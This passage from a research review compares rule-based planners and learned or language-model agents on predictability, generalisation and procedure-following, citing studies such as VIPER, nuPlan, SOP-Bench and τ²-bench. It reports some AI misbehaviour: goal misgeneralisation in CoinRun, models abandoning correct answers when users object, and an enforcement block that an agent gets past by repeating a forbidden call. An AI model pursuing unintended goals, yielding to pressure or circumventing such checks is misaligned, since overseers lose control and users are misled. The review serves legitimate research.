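The refund agent can surprise a clerk in the same way. If the clerk knows every method but doesn't know that the customer's card has expired, the clerk will predict a refund, but the agent will ship a new kettle. Reading the library more carefully would not help, because the missing fact is in the customer's account.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, find that surprises are most likely when the software acts without having just been given an instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Readable rules can help only with the lack of understanding. Flight crews usually noticed a problem from the aircraft's unexpected movement, and seldom from the displays of the software's state.

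Designers often replied to such cases that the system "performed as designed". That may be true, and an investigator with the rules and a full log could confirm it afterwards, but it is little help to a crew that expected something else. Woods and Sarter also report that training managers did not have enough time to teach the whole system, so airlines taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

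An HTN planner has one advantage here over flight software that reacts from moment to moment. It plans ahead, so it can show the clerk "ship_replacement" before the agent acts, and she doesn't have to work through the rules herself. If something changes and the agent makes a new plan, the advantage is lost unless someone looks at the new plan before the agent starts on it.

### Predicting language models

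None of these human experiments involved a language-model agent. Two papers from 2026 measure how well language models can be predicted, but they use other models or statistical methods to make the predictions rather than people.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they will do with what they actually do. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, for each subject in a large multiple-choice exam. Averaging other models' rates predicts the model's ranking of subjects with a correlation of 0.37. This is weak, accounting for only about 14 percent of the variation, but it is better than the model's predictions about itself, even in the most favourable setup the researchers could construct. For this behaviour, at least, a supervisor would do better to look at the records of similar models than to ask the agent what it will do. This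 comparison does not cover predictions based on the reasoning a model writes as it works.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. It fits a statistical model to some of a language model's answers and uses it to predict others, such as the answers to a third framing of a problem from the answers to two other framings. More capable language models behaved more coherently across settings, so predicting their answers accurately required less information about each new setting. If this pattern holds for agents, people may be able to predict a learned policy better from its past behaviour even though its parameters remain unreadable.

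People can also learn what to expect from a rule-based agent by watching it. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants watched three runs of a scripted agent in a small grid world, then the first nineteen moves of a fourth run, and predicted the next five. The agents were finite-state machines, which switch between behaviours according to fixed rules. Because participants saw only the agent's behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how much reading the script would have helped them.

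None of these three papers reports a score for people predicting language-model agents that could be compared with the 63 and 71 percent that Hase and Bansal's students reached without explanations. No experiment in this section tested whether people who read an HTN library can predict a plan. To compare the two directly, researchers would give some people the refund library and others a record of a language-model agent's past runs, then ask both groups what their agent will do with new requests. Some requests would have to be unusual, such as one from a customer with an expired card, because the pilots would have looked well prepared if they had been tested only on routine cases. The researchers would also need to vary the size of the library, since six possible plans are far easier to keep in mind than a million.

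## Experiments comparing program-like and neural policies in changed conditions

An agent's past behaviour is a good guide to its next action only while conditions stay similar. Researchers therefore develop a policy in one set of conditions and test it in another. Several have compared neural policies with readable programs in this way. In many of these experiments no person wrote the program, and in some it was a copy of a neural network.

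### Turning a neural policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions. At each step, the agent compares one measurement with a threshold and follows the matching branch, until it reaches an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, an algorithm that trains such a tree to imitate a neural policy. It repeats four steps:

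1. Let a policy play several games and record the situations that come up. The neural policy plays in the first round, and the newest tree plays in every later round.
2. Ask the neural policy what it would do in each recorded situation.
3. Draw a sample from all the situations so far, favouring those in which a wrong action is costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample with a standard algorithm.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the neural policy would never reach, and it must learn what to do there. The weight of a situation s in step 3 is

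w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward if the neural policy plays on from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if action a comes first. Suppose V is 10 in two situations in the video game Pong. The worst action might lower the total to 9.99 when the ball is on the far side of the screen, and to 9 when the ball is about to reach the paddle. VIPER then samples the second situation a hundred times as often, because the possible loss is a hundred times as large.

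VIPER's weights keep the tree small. For Atari's Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the neural policy's perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. A policy can therefore be inspectable even if nobody wrote it. However, people did choose the tree's inputs, which were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image that the neural policy used.

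The tree is also much easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues measured how far five game situations could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per situation for the tree. For a neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the situations and produced no answer for the fifth after an hour.

A simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, shows why such checks are worth doing. VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a verifier then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the fault was specific to the tree copied from it. Bastani and colleagues added one node by hand to override the bad decision and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree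 never loses. They could not tell whether the network would lose from some other position.

As decision trees grow, they become too hard for people to read before they become too hard to verify. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can trace the rules behind any one action of a deep VIPER tree but can't work out on their own what the tree will do. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits trees to 32 leaves, but says its tree for swinging up a pole may still be too large to interpret exactly. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4 percent less than the neural network.

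Later work tries to shrink such trees or measure how readable they are. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from distilled trees. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses running time and memory use as substitutes for human judgement, because user studies are expensive. However, Hase and Bansal's students could not reliably tell which explanations helped them predict a network, and there is little reason to expect memory use to be a better guide.

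Language models can now write control programs. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code write a policy and revise it after feedback. The finished program runs without a language model. *Code to Control* (2026) applies a similar approach to Atari games and simulated robots. Its programs choose actions faster than a neural policy. A revision can make a program worse, so the researchers have to keep the best version found so far. Engineers can read these programs, although a learned policy wrote them.

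### The claim that programs generalise better

Several influential papers reported that programs cope better than neural policies with unfamiliar conditions. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) trained controllers for the TORCS racing simulator and ran them on other tracks, where a neural policy crashed significantly more often than their program. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Karel, a robot that moves around a grid. Their system, LEAPS, found programs on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells. On 100 by 100 grids, the programs kept a perfect score of 1.00 in two tasks, while neural policies fell to between 0 and 0.04. A VIPER decision tree scored only 0 and 0.10, so a tree structure was not enough to keep a policy's score high.

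Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the earlier comparisons had put the neural policies at a disadvantage. On the racing tracks, they thought, the programs coped with sharper turns because they drove more slowly. The reward for a neural policy at each moment was

r = βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

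where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. When the car points straight ahead, this simplifies to r = v(β − |d|), so driving faster pays whenever |d| is below β. The earlier work set β to 1. Rajabpour and colleagues halved it, which makes speed pay only close to the centre line.

The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages show how many of the cautious models finished on a new track.

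| Track | Program | Neural policy, β = 1 | Neural policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Most of the cautious policies finished tracks on which the original policies had crashed. But the percentages include only models that had learned to complete their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg, so "100%" for Aalborg means four models. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also crash on new tracks if their training had found faster ways around the old ones.

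In the Karel tasks, a small network received only the cells around the robot and the robot's last action, whereas an earlier network had received the whole grid. The small network kept a perfect score on the large grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the LEAPS programs. Both approaches failed on the large grid in the fifth task. A maze policy with this limited information can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

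The third test, driving out of a parking space between two cars, was less favourable to neural policies. The space was tighter in the test than in training. Neural policies succeeded in 86 percent of training cases but only 18 percent of test cases, while programs in the form of state machines went from 26 to 16 percent. Training results therefore predicted test performance much better for the programs, although their success rate was too low for practical use. Two of the 30 state machines solved every test case, but none of the 15 neural policies did.

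Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a task that should suit programs, a maze with wide corridors in which following a wall no longer works. A language model wrote and revised programs until one solved the maze with breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores routes in order of length. The program scored 1.00 on small and large mazes, while a neural policy with memory scored about 0.1 on both. But the comparison has a weakness of the kind they criticise in earlier work, because the winning program read the whole map, including the goal's position, while the task assumes that the agent can sense only nearby cells.

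In a later version for the ICML conference, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the same team argues that generalization depends on two requirements rather than on whether the policy is a program or a network. The chosen form of policy must be able to express a solution that works in the new conditions, and the training method must be able to find it. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) supports this view with results from classical planning. It attributes the failures of its neural policies partly to known limits on what their type of network can express, and hardly at all to deep learning or reinforcement learning as such.

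This removes much of the evidence that programs are inherently more robust, but they are still readable. An engineer who finds "follow the right-hand wall" in a program can work out that it will handle a larger maze but fail in one with wide corridors. If a network had learned the same behavior, the engineer would have to test it in both mazes.

### Rules and learned planners in simulated traffic

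Driving provides a larger comparison, with hand-written rules. The simulator nuPlan uses 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. In each 15-second scenario, a planner can score up to 100 points for making progress, driving comfortably, obeying the speed limit and avoiding collisions. Causing a collision usually reduces the score to zero. The other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

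Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested planners on 1,118 scenarios, a set known as Val14. With reactive traffic, the best learned planner in their comparison scored 72. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000, scored 77. It follows the centre of the lane and sets the car's acceleration with one formula:

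dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safety margin. An engineer chooses the constants a and δ. On an empty road, the acceleration falls to zero as the car reaches its target speed. If the gap shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term is 4 and the car brakes hard.

Dauner and colleagues extended this rule into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting fifteen options for four seconds each and picks the one with the best score. If that option would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. A version of this planner beat 24 other teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. That version added a learned component, which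 adjusted only the part of the planned path beyond the next two seconds and did not improve the driving.

The learned planners did poorly partly because imitating a driver is a different task from driving. A small network called PDM-Open was the best at forecasting the path a human driver had taken, with a score of 86, but it scored only 54 when it controlled the car in traffic that reacted to it. Its small errors accumulated, and in one example the car left the road. VIPER's training addresses the same problem by running the tree in the game and training it on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

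PDM-Closed could not change lanes, and it scored its options with a formula much like the benchmark's own. Dauner and colleagues had not tested it in unfamiliar towns or new types of scenario. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenarios with construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and lane changes in traffic. They did not retrain the planners for it.

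| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 10 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 4 |

Every planner in the table lost more than half its points. Rule-based planning stayed ahead, but PDM-Closed's score of 42 overstates how well it drove. It scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the lane it was supposed to enter, because it earned points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. At accident sites, it stopped behind the wrecked cars and scored zero. Someone who had read its rules could have predicted both results, because no rule lets the car change lanes.

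This limit had not shown up on Val14. Hallgarten and colleagues found 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of the low scores came from faults in the simulation, such as a car whose starting position was off the road, and eight came from unrealistically dangerous behaviour by other simulated cars. Thirteen came from basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line, and the remaining ten from collisions with pedestrians or merging cars. No scenario required the planner to negotiate a lane change.

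Learned planners have since improved. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) gives the following scores on Val14:

| Planner | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.87 | 82.80 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 90.43 | 83.31 |

The paper's own system, Intent2Drive, which also considers the passenger's wishes, scores 93.02 in recorded traffic and 84.05 in reactive traffic. The newer planners have nearly or fully caught up when other cars repeat recorded human driving, but trail by eight or nine points when those cars react. One possible reason is that the reactive cars follow IDM and keep strictly to the centre of the lane, unlike the human drivers in the training data. The comparison may also omit the strongest learned planner, which *Mosaic* (2026) identifies as GIGAFLOW.

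Rule-based planners have improved as well. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents RAD, a planner which has no learned components and can change lanes. It beats PDM-Closed on Val14 and, by 5.34 points, on Test14-hard, a set of scenarios researchers chose because PDM-Closed did badly on them. Many of these scenarios needed only a lane change. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) answers the objection that PDM-Closed wins by copying the benchmark's scoring formula. A textbook planner with its own scoring formula reaches 90.0 on Val14 in recorded traffic, only 2.8 points below PDM-Closed.

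Val14 therefore no longer separates the best planners well in recorded traffic, and the nuPlan results as a whole do not support the idea that written rules must perform worse than learned policies. nuPlan gives every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of nearby objects, so these scores are weak evidence of how the planners would drive on public roads.

Some designers now combine the two approaches. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lets PDM-Closed drive until all fifteen of its options score zero, then hands control to a learned policy that drives more assertively. The handover clearly shows an observer that the rules offer no acceptable option. But the learned policy that takes over in these situations tends to overfit to the other drivers it encountered in training.

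### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A car that stops behind an accident has visibly failed, but a learned policy can also fail by competently doing something other than its intended task. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

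For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. They saw the same thing in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

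The reward was correct in both cases, but "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same points in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

An agent that has failed to learn the intended goal can still reach it often. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right picked it up in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in the way.

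More varied training can prevent the error. Langosco and colleagues found that it became less common as they randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect it anywhere. The 2023 paper proposes a method called ACE, which continues training in the changed levels without rewards. These remedies are easy to apply to CoinRun because the researchers already know that the coin's position matters. A shop would have to notice a similar coincidence in its own data, for example that every customer with a valid refund claim had also attached a photo.

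A programmer could make the same mistake by writing "move right until you reach the wall". The program would behave just as wrongly, but a reader could see that no line refers to the coin. Distilling a learned policy into a decision tree might also reveal the error, if the tree could use the coin's position but no branch did. If a branch did use it, the reader would still need to test the policy with the coin somewhere else, because in the training levels the coin's position also marks the end of the level.

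## Experiments with language-model agents that are given a procedure as text

A language-model agent can be given written instructions, such as a shop's refund rules, whereas the CoinRun agent could not be told in words to collect the coin. These instructions are only advisory, so the agent may not follow them. Researchers test such agents either by repeating a task to see how much their behaviour varies or by supplying a written procedure and checking whether they get the right result.

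### Measuring consistency on five runs

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on scales from 0 to 1. For outcome consistency, they run each task several times and record the share of successful runs, p̂. The score is an average over all T tasks:

C_outcome = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

For sequence consistency, they compare the agent's actions in every pair of runs. The edit distance between two runs is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of actions into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer list gives a number d between 0 and 1. For one task, the score is

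C_sequence = 1 − (average of d over all pairs of runs)

Suppose a language-model agent handles the request about the cracked kettle five times, and the shop counts a run as successful if the customer gets a new kettle.

| Run | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | find_order, match_name, ship_replacement, write_to_customer, close_ticket | success |
| 4 | find_order, match_name, ship_replacement, close_ticket, write_to_customer | success |
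| 5 | find_order, match_name, assign_to_supervisor, write_to_customer, close_ticket | failure |

Four of the five runs succeed, so p̂ is 0.8 and outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

The five runs form ten pairs. The three pairs among runs 1, 2 and 3 have a distance of 0. Run 4 differs from each of those runs in two of five positions, which gives three pairs with a distance of 0.4. Run 5 differs from each of runs 1, 2 and 3 in one position, which gives three pairs with a distance of 0.2. Runs 4 and 5 differ from each other in three positions, so their distance is 0.6. The distances add up to 2.4 and average 0.24, so sequence consistency is 0.76.

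The best prediction anyone can make from these runs is that the next one will follow the most common sequence, which occurred three times out of five. Low consistency therefore limits how well people can predict an agent, however carefully they study its past behaviour.

Both scores need careful interpretation. An agent that fails a task five times out of five has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If it improves to one success in five, its score falls to 0.36, and with two successes it falls to 0.04. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2. The sequence score doesn't measure consequences. Closing the ticket too early affects the score more than sending the customer to a supervisor does, although only the second affects whether she gets her kettle.

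### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning, and it prescribes no procedure. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers under a written company policy. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

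Where possible, the researchers set the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but the runs still differed. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many requests a server is handling at once. This can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

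Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models became substantially more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. That would fit the idea that a written policy makes an agent more consistent, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

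The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order, as in run 4 of the kettle example. An agent would therefore look more consistent to an auditor who checks only which tools it used than to one who also checks the order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Part of the difference in outcome consistency could also arise because a weak model that fails every time receives the highest consistency score.

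After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its work. Recent models were better calibrated. But even a perfectly calibrated agent can report the same confidence every time, which would not help a supervisor decide which requests to check. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

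The agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Rewording the task hurt their performance more, though the effect varied widely between models. An agent given a procedure as text can therefore produce different results from two wordings that a clerk would treat as the same rule.

These findings come from two benchmarks, each tested with one agent program, and the 26 airline tasks are a small sample. An earlier preprint contained an error in the outcome consistency calculation, so figures other works took from it may be wrong.

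### Stable order, varying arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the order of an agent's tool calls separately from their arguments, such as the amount passed to pay_refund. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times (1,140 runs). A typical task was to find an email, look up its sender and schedule a meeting. The agents had ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, and their instructions prescribed no steps. The temperature was 1.0, the default for most providers.

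The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average sequence consistency of 0.87 by the same edit-distance formula. The arguments varied more, averaging 0.69. This score is the number of arguments two calls share divided by the number of distinct arguments across both. If two runs write to the same customer in different words, the calls share one of three distinct arguments (the address, but neither of the two texts) and score 0.33.

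Vague requests made the agents less consistent. The argument score was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones such as "What should I focus on this week?", and sequence consistency fell from 0.89 to 0.79. The choice of model had no statistically significant effect on the argument score. A shop that wants steadier behaviour may therefore gain more from clearer instructions than from a different model, although there were only four vague tasks.

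When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time. Yagubyan recommends comparing those steps with a reference run to catch most deviations early. But most of the tasks needed only two or three tool calls, so the runs had few later steps in which to diverge. The result may not hold for agents that take dozens of steps.

Agents that kept to the same sequence also succeeded more often. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task at a sequence consistency of 0.90. The more consistent half succeeded 90 percent of the time, and the rest 61 percent. Variation in arguments, which Yagubyan calls benign, had no detectable link to success.

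That conclusion is too strong for tasks that involve money. Paying $600 instead of $60 on the same order produces an argument score of 0.33, the same as rewording a letter. The scoring rules for success checked only certain key arguments, and many of the others, such as search phrases, can vary harmlessly. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. A shop that monitored only the sequence of tool calls would miss a refund agent that made the right calls in the right sequence but paid the wrong amount.

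The wording of an agent's output is a poor guide to how consistently it acts. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5 percent of final answers matched word for word, even when the agents had used the same tools. Dhage ran two small open models 100 times on each of two four-step tasks. Without added controls, between 42 and 91 percent of the complete records matched the most common one exactly. Most mismatches were in the wording of the plan the model wrote before starting, while the tools and their order hardly changed.

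Yagubyan tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. The newer models may perform at different levels, but the distinction between the order of steps and the content of each step still applies.

### Company rules in the prompt

More recently, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that covers an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent has the company's rules in its instructions, and another model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state and meets the task's requirements for the conversation.

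The agent attempted each task four times. The table shows the average success rate for a single run and the share of tasks the agent solved in all four runs. The last column gives the share it would have solved in all four if every task in that domain had been equally hard and the runs had been independent. For the airline domain, that is 0.64⁴, or about 0.17.

| Domain | Rules that prescribe an order | Success in one run | Success in all four runs | Four successes if all tasks were equally hard |
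|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Shop | 3.6% | 80% | 60% | 41% |
| Telephone company | 54.0% | 38% | 19% | 2% |

The agent solved many more tasks four times in a row than the last column would suggest, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Repeated tests can therefore show supervisors which kinds of request it handles reliably. But one run per request is not enough. On the airline tasks, a company that relied on the single-run figure of 64 percent would overestimate by 18 percentage points the share of requests that the agent handles correctly every time.

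Agents had the most trouble with the telephone company's rules, which also prescribe an order most often. In a typical procedure, the agent diagnoses a fault, instructs the customer and then checks whether the instruction worked. The comparison doesn't prove that order is the cause, because the customer must also carry out some steps on their own phone.

The agent was much more successful at refusing forbidden requests than at completing permitted ones. At the telephone company, it succeeded in 72 percent of runs that required it to prevent a forbidden change, but in only 18 percent of runs that required it to make a permitted change properly. It made the permitted change correctly in all four runs for only 4 percent of those tasks.

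Laying out the procedure more clearly had mixed results. Kang and colleagues converted each policy into a graph, with a node for every step and branches for every decision, and put the graph in the agent's instructions. The number of airline tasks solved in all four runs rose from 23 to 24 out of 50. On telephone tasks, it rose from 10 to 13 out of 40, and all the improvement came from the agent refusing forbidden changes. On shop tasks, it fell from 23 to 14 out of 40. The agent had the whole procedure in a form close to a method library, but it still had to keep track of its place in it.

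### Which procedures cause errors

Kang and colleagues note that FlowBench, a 2024 benchmark, found that even strong models struggled to follow workflows reliably. Later benchmarks use procedures modelled on real business work and show more clearly where the errors come from.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,411 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for work such as patient registration, aircraft inspection and fraud detection. The agent receives the procedure, the details of a case and between 3 and 26 tools. The reported success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's final output matches the correct answer, so an agent can pass without following the procedure.

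Claude 4 Opus with ReAct had the best average, 72 percent. In ReAct, the model writes down its reasoning before each tool call. The table shows the same agent's results on nine of the thirteen procedures, ordered by the difficulty that three experts assigned to them.

| Procedure | Difficulty, from 1 to 10 | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient registration | 4.3 | 6 | 100% |
| Warehouse package inspection | 4.7 | 12 | 65% |
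| Dangerous goods | 5.0 | 5 | 83% |
| Aircraft inspection | 6.7 | 7 | 97% |
| Content flagging | 7.7 | 4 | 27% |
| Business verification | 8.3 | 8 | 31% |
| Video classification | 8.3 | 25 | 94% |
| Referral fraud, harder version | 8.7 | 6 | 96% |
| Video annotation | 9.7 | 26 | 38% |

The experts' difficulty ratings are a poor guide to the agent's results. The experts considered the warehouse procedure one of the easiest, but the agent got a third of those cases wrong. It got nearly all cases right under the harder fraud procedure, which has 28 steps and 12 decision points. A manager who judges a procedure simple therefore can't assume that an agent will follow it correctly.

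Vague instructions are one likely cause of failure. The content-flagging procedure does not list its thresholds and decision criteria explicitly, so the agent has to infer them from the text. Nandi and colleagues also show a page from a real hospital procedure that tells staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do this or why it needs doing twice. Experienced staff can fill such gaps from their knowledge of the job. Schabert and Peters suspect from the SOP-Bench results that the main obstacle is a lack of specific instructions rather than complexity.

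Unnecessary tools cause errors too. The video annotation task needs only 6 of its 26 tools, and some of the others have similar functions. When the researchers removed the 20 unnecessary tools, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 21 to 37 percent. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, tests whether agents make the right tool calls under the rules of organisations such as a bank and a library. GPT-4o passed 69 percent of its tasks with the full list of tools and 79 percent with an "oracle" list chosen for the task. The smaller GPT-4o mini improved from 44 to 70 percent. Both are older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also improved with a shorter list. Unnecessary tools can't be the whole explanation for agents' errors, since Claude 4 Opus did very well on video classification with 25 tools.

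The program around the model can matter as much as the procedure. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus followed the same procedure in both setups but succeeded in 97 percent of cases with ReAct and only 45 percent with a simpler tool-calling loop. With ReAct, success rates fell between versions 4 and 4.5, from 69 to 63 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 72 to 68 percent for Claude Opus. Differences of this size could partly be chance, but they don't suggest that upgrading the model fixes the problem. The tests include no model newer than the Claude 4.5 family, so they don't cover the models of late 2026.

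### Many options and messy conversations

Some procedures are hard because they offer many options at once. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) contains 397 tasks drawn from the internal use of language models at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The model has no tools. It reads a procedure of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), usually with a customer conversation, and must choose the reply or classification that the procedure prescribes. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.2.

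The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100 and gave fully correct answers in 132 tasks, or one in three. A model that was always wrong could still score 20 from the credit for format.

Wang and colleagues divide the procedures into deep ones, with long chains of steps, and wide ones, with few levels but many alternatives at each. Wide procedures had an average of about 58 possible end points. The best model scored 64 on deep procedures and 32 on wide ones. After subtracting the credit for format, these scores correspond to roughly 55 and 15 percent correct answers. Long chains were therefore less of a problem than many alternatives, which fits the good results on the 28-step fraud procedure in SOP-Bench.

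In deep procedures, models often skipped steps because they wrongly treated the conditions for a later step as already met. An HTN planner can't make this mistake if its recorded facts are correct. Models also had trouble with exceptions. When a procedure gave step 9 priority over step 3 for queries involving both, they often followed step 3, the more general rule.

Many other errors came from misreading the conversation. One customer threatened to file a complaint but then said he would let the matter slide, and models still recorded a complaint. Another was driving during the call, so the transcript mixed her answers with announcements from the car's navigation system, and models missed her "yes". The researchers counted 177 answers in which the best model made errors in following the procedure, 166 in which it misread the conversation and 60 in which it miscalculated. Some answers had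 more than one kind of error.

A hierarchical planner would still have the second problem. Its methods start from facts such as "the customer accepts a replacement", which a person or a program has to extract from what the customer wrote. If a language model does this, it can misread the message before the planner applies any rule.

The low scores do not represent ordinary business work, because Wang and colleagues chose cases that users had identified as trouble spots and deliberately left some logical inconsistencies in the procedures. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The later version, *SOP-Maze* (2026), divides the material into 3,422 subtasks and still reports that nearly all leading models struggle with it.

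## Experiments in which software enforces the procedure on a language model

A language model that has a whole procedure in its instructions must keep track of which step it is on, and it often loses track. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, so several research groups have moved some or all of the control over the order of steps from the model to software. The table lists their designs in order of how much freedom they leave the model, from most to least.

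| Design | What chooses the next step | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| A separate verifier advises the agent | The agent | Nearly everything, including whether the agent takes the advice |
| A server releases one instruction at a time | The server for instructions, the model for tool calls within each | Tool calls, their arguments and any decision within a step |
| A controller permits one tool in each state | The controller | Arguments and wording |
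| An expert's program calls the model for subtasks | The program | The model's answers, and any branch that depends on them |
| A model writes a program once, and the program then runs on its own | The program | Nothing, or the answers to a few fixed model calls |

### A verifier that follows along

Kang and colleagues had mixed results when they put a graph of the company's policy in the agent's instructions. Results improved when they gave the graph to a second model, the verifier. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier reads the conversation and moves through the graph from the last recorded position, checking whether the conversation meets each step's condition. A delivery date must be confirmed by a tool result, but the customer's own statement is enough to establish consent. At the first unfinished step, the verifier stops and tells the agent what to do. Ordinary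 code stores the position, so neither model has to keep track of it.

The agent can ignore this advice. If it tries to change the database before the procedure allows it, the software blocks the call and runs the verifier again. But the software blocks only one such call per customer message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT 5.4 solved in all four runs.

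| Domain | Agent alone | Verifier checks database changes only | Verifier follows the whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46 | 58 | 62 |
| Shop | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| Telephone company | 19 | 20 | 61 |

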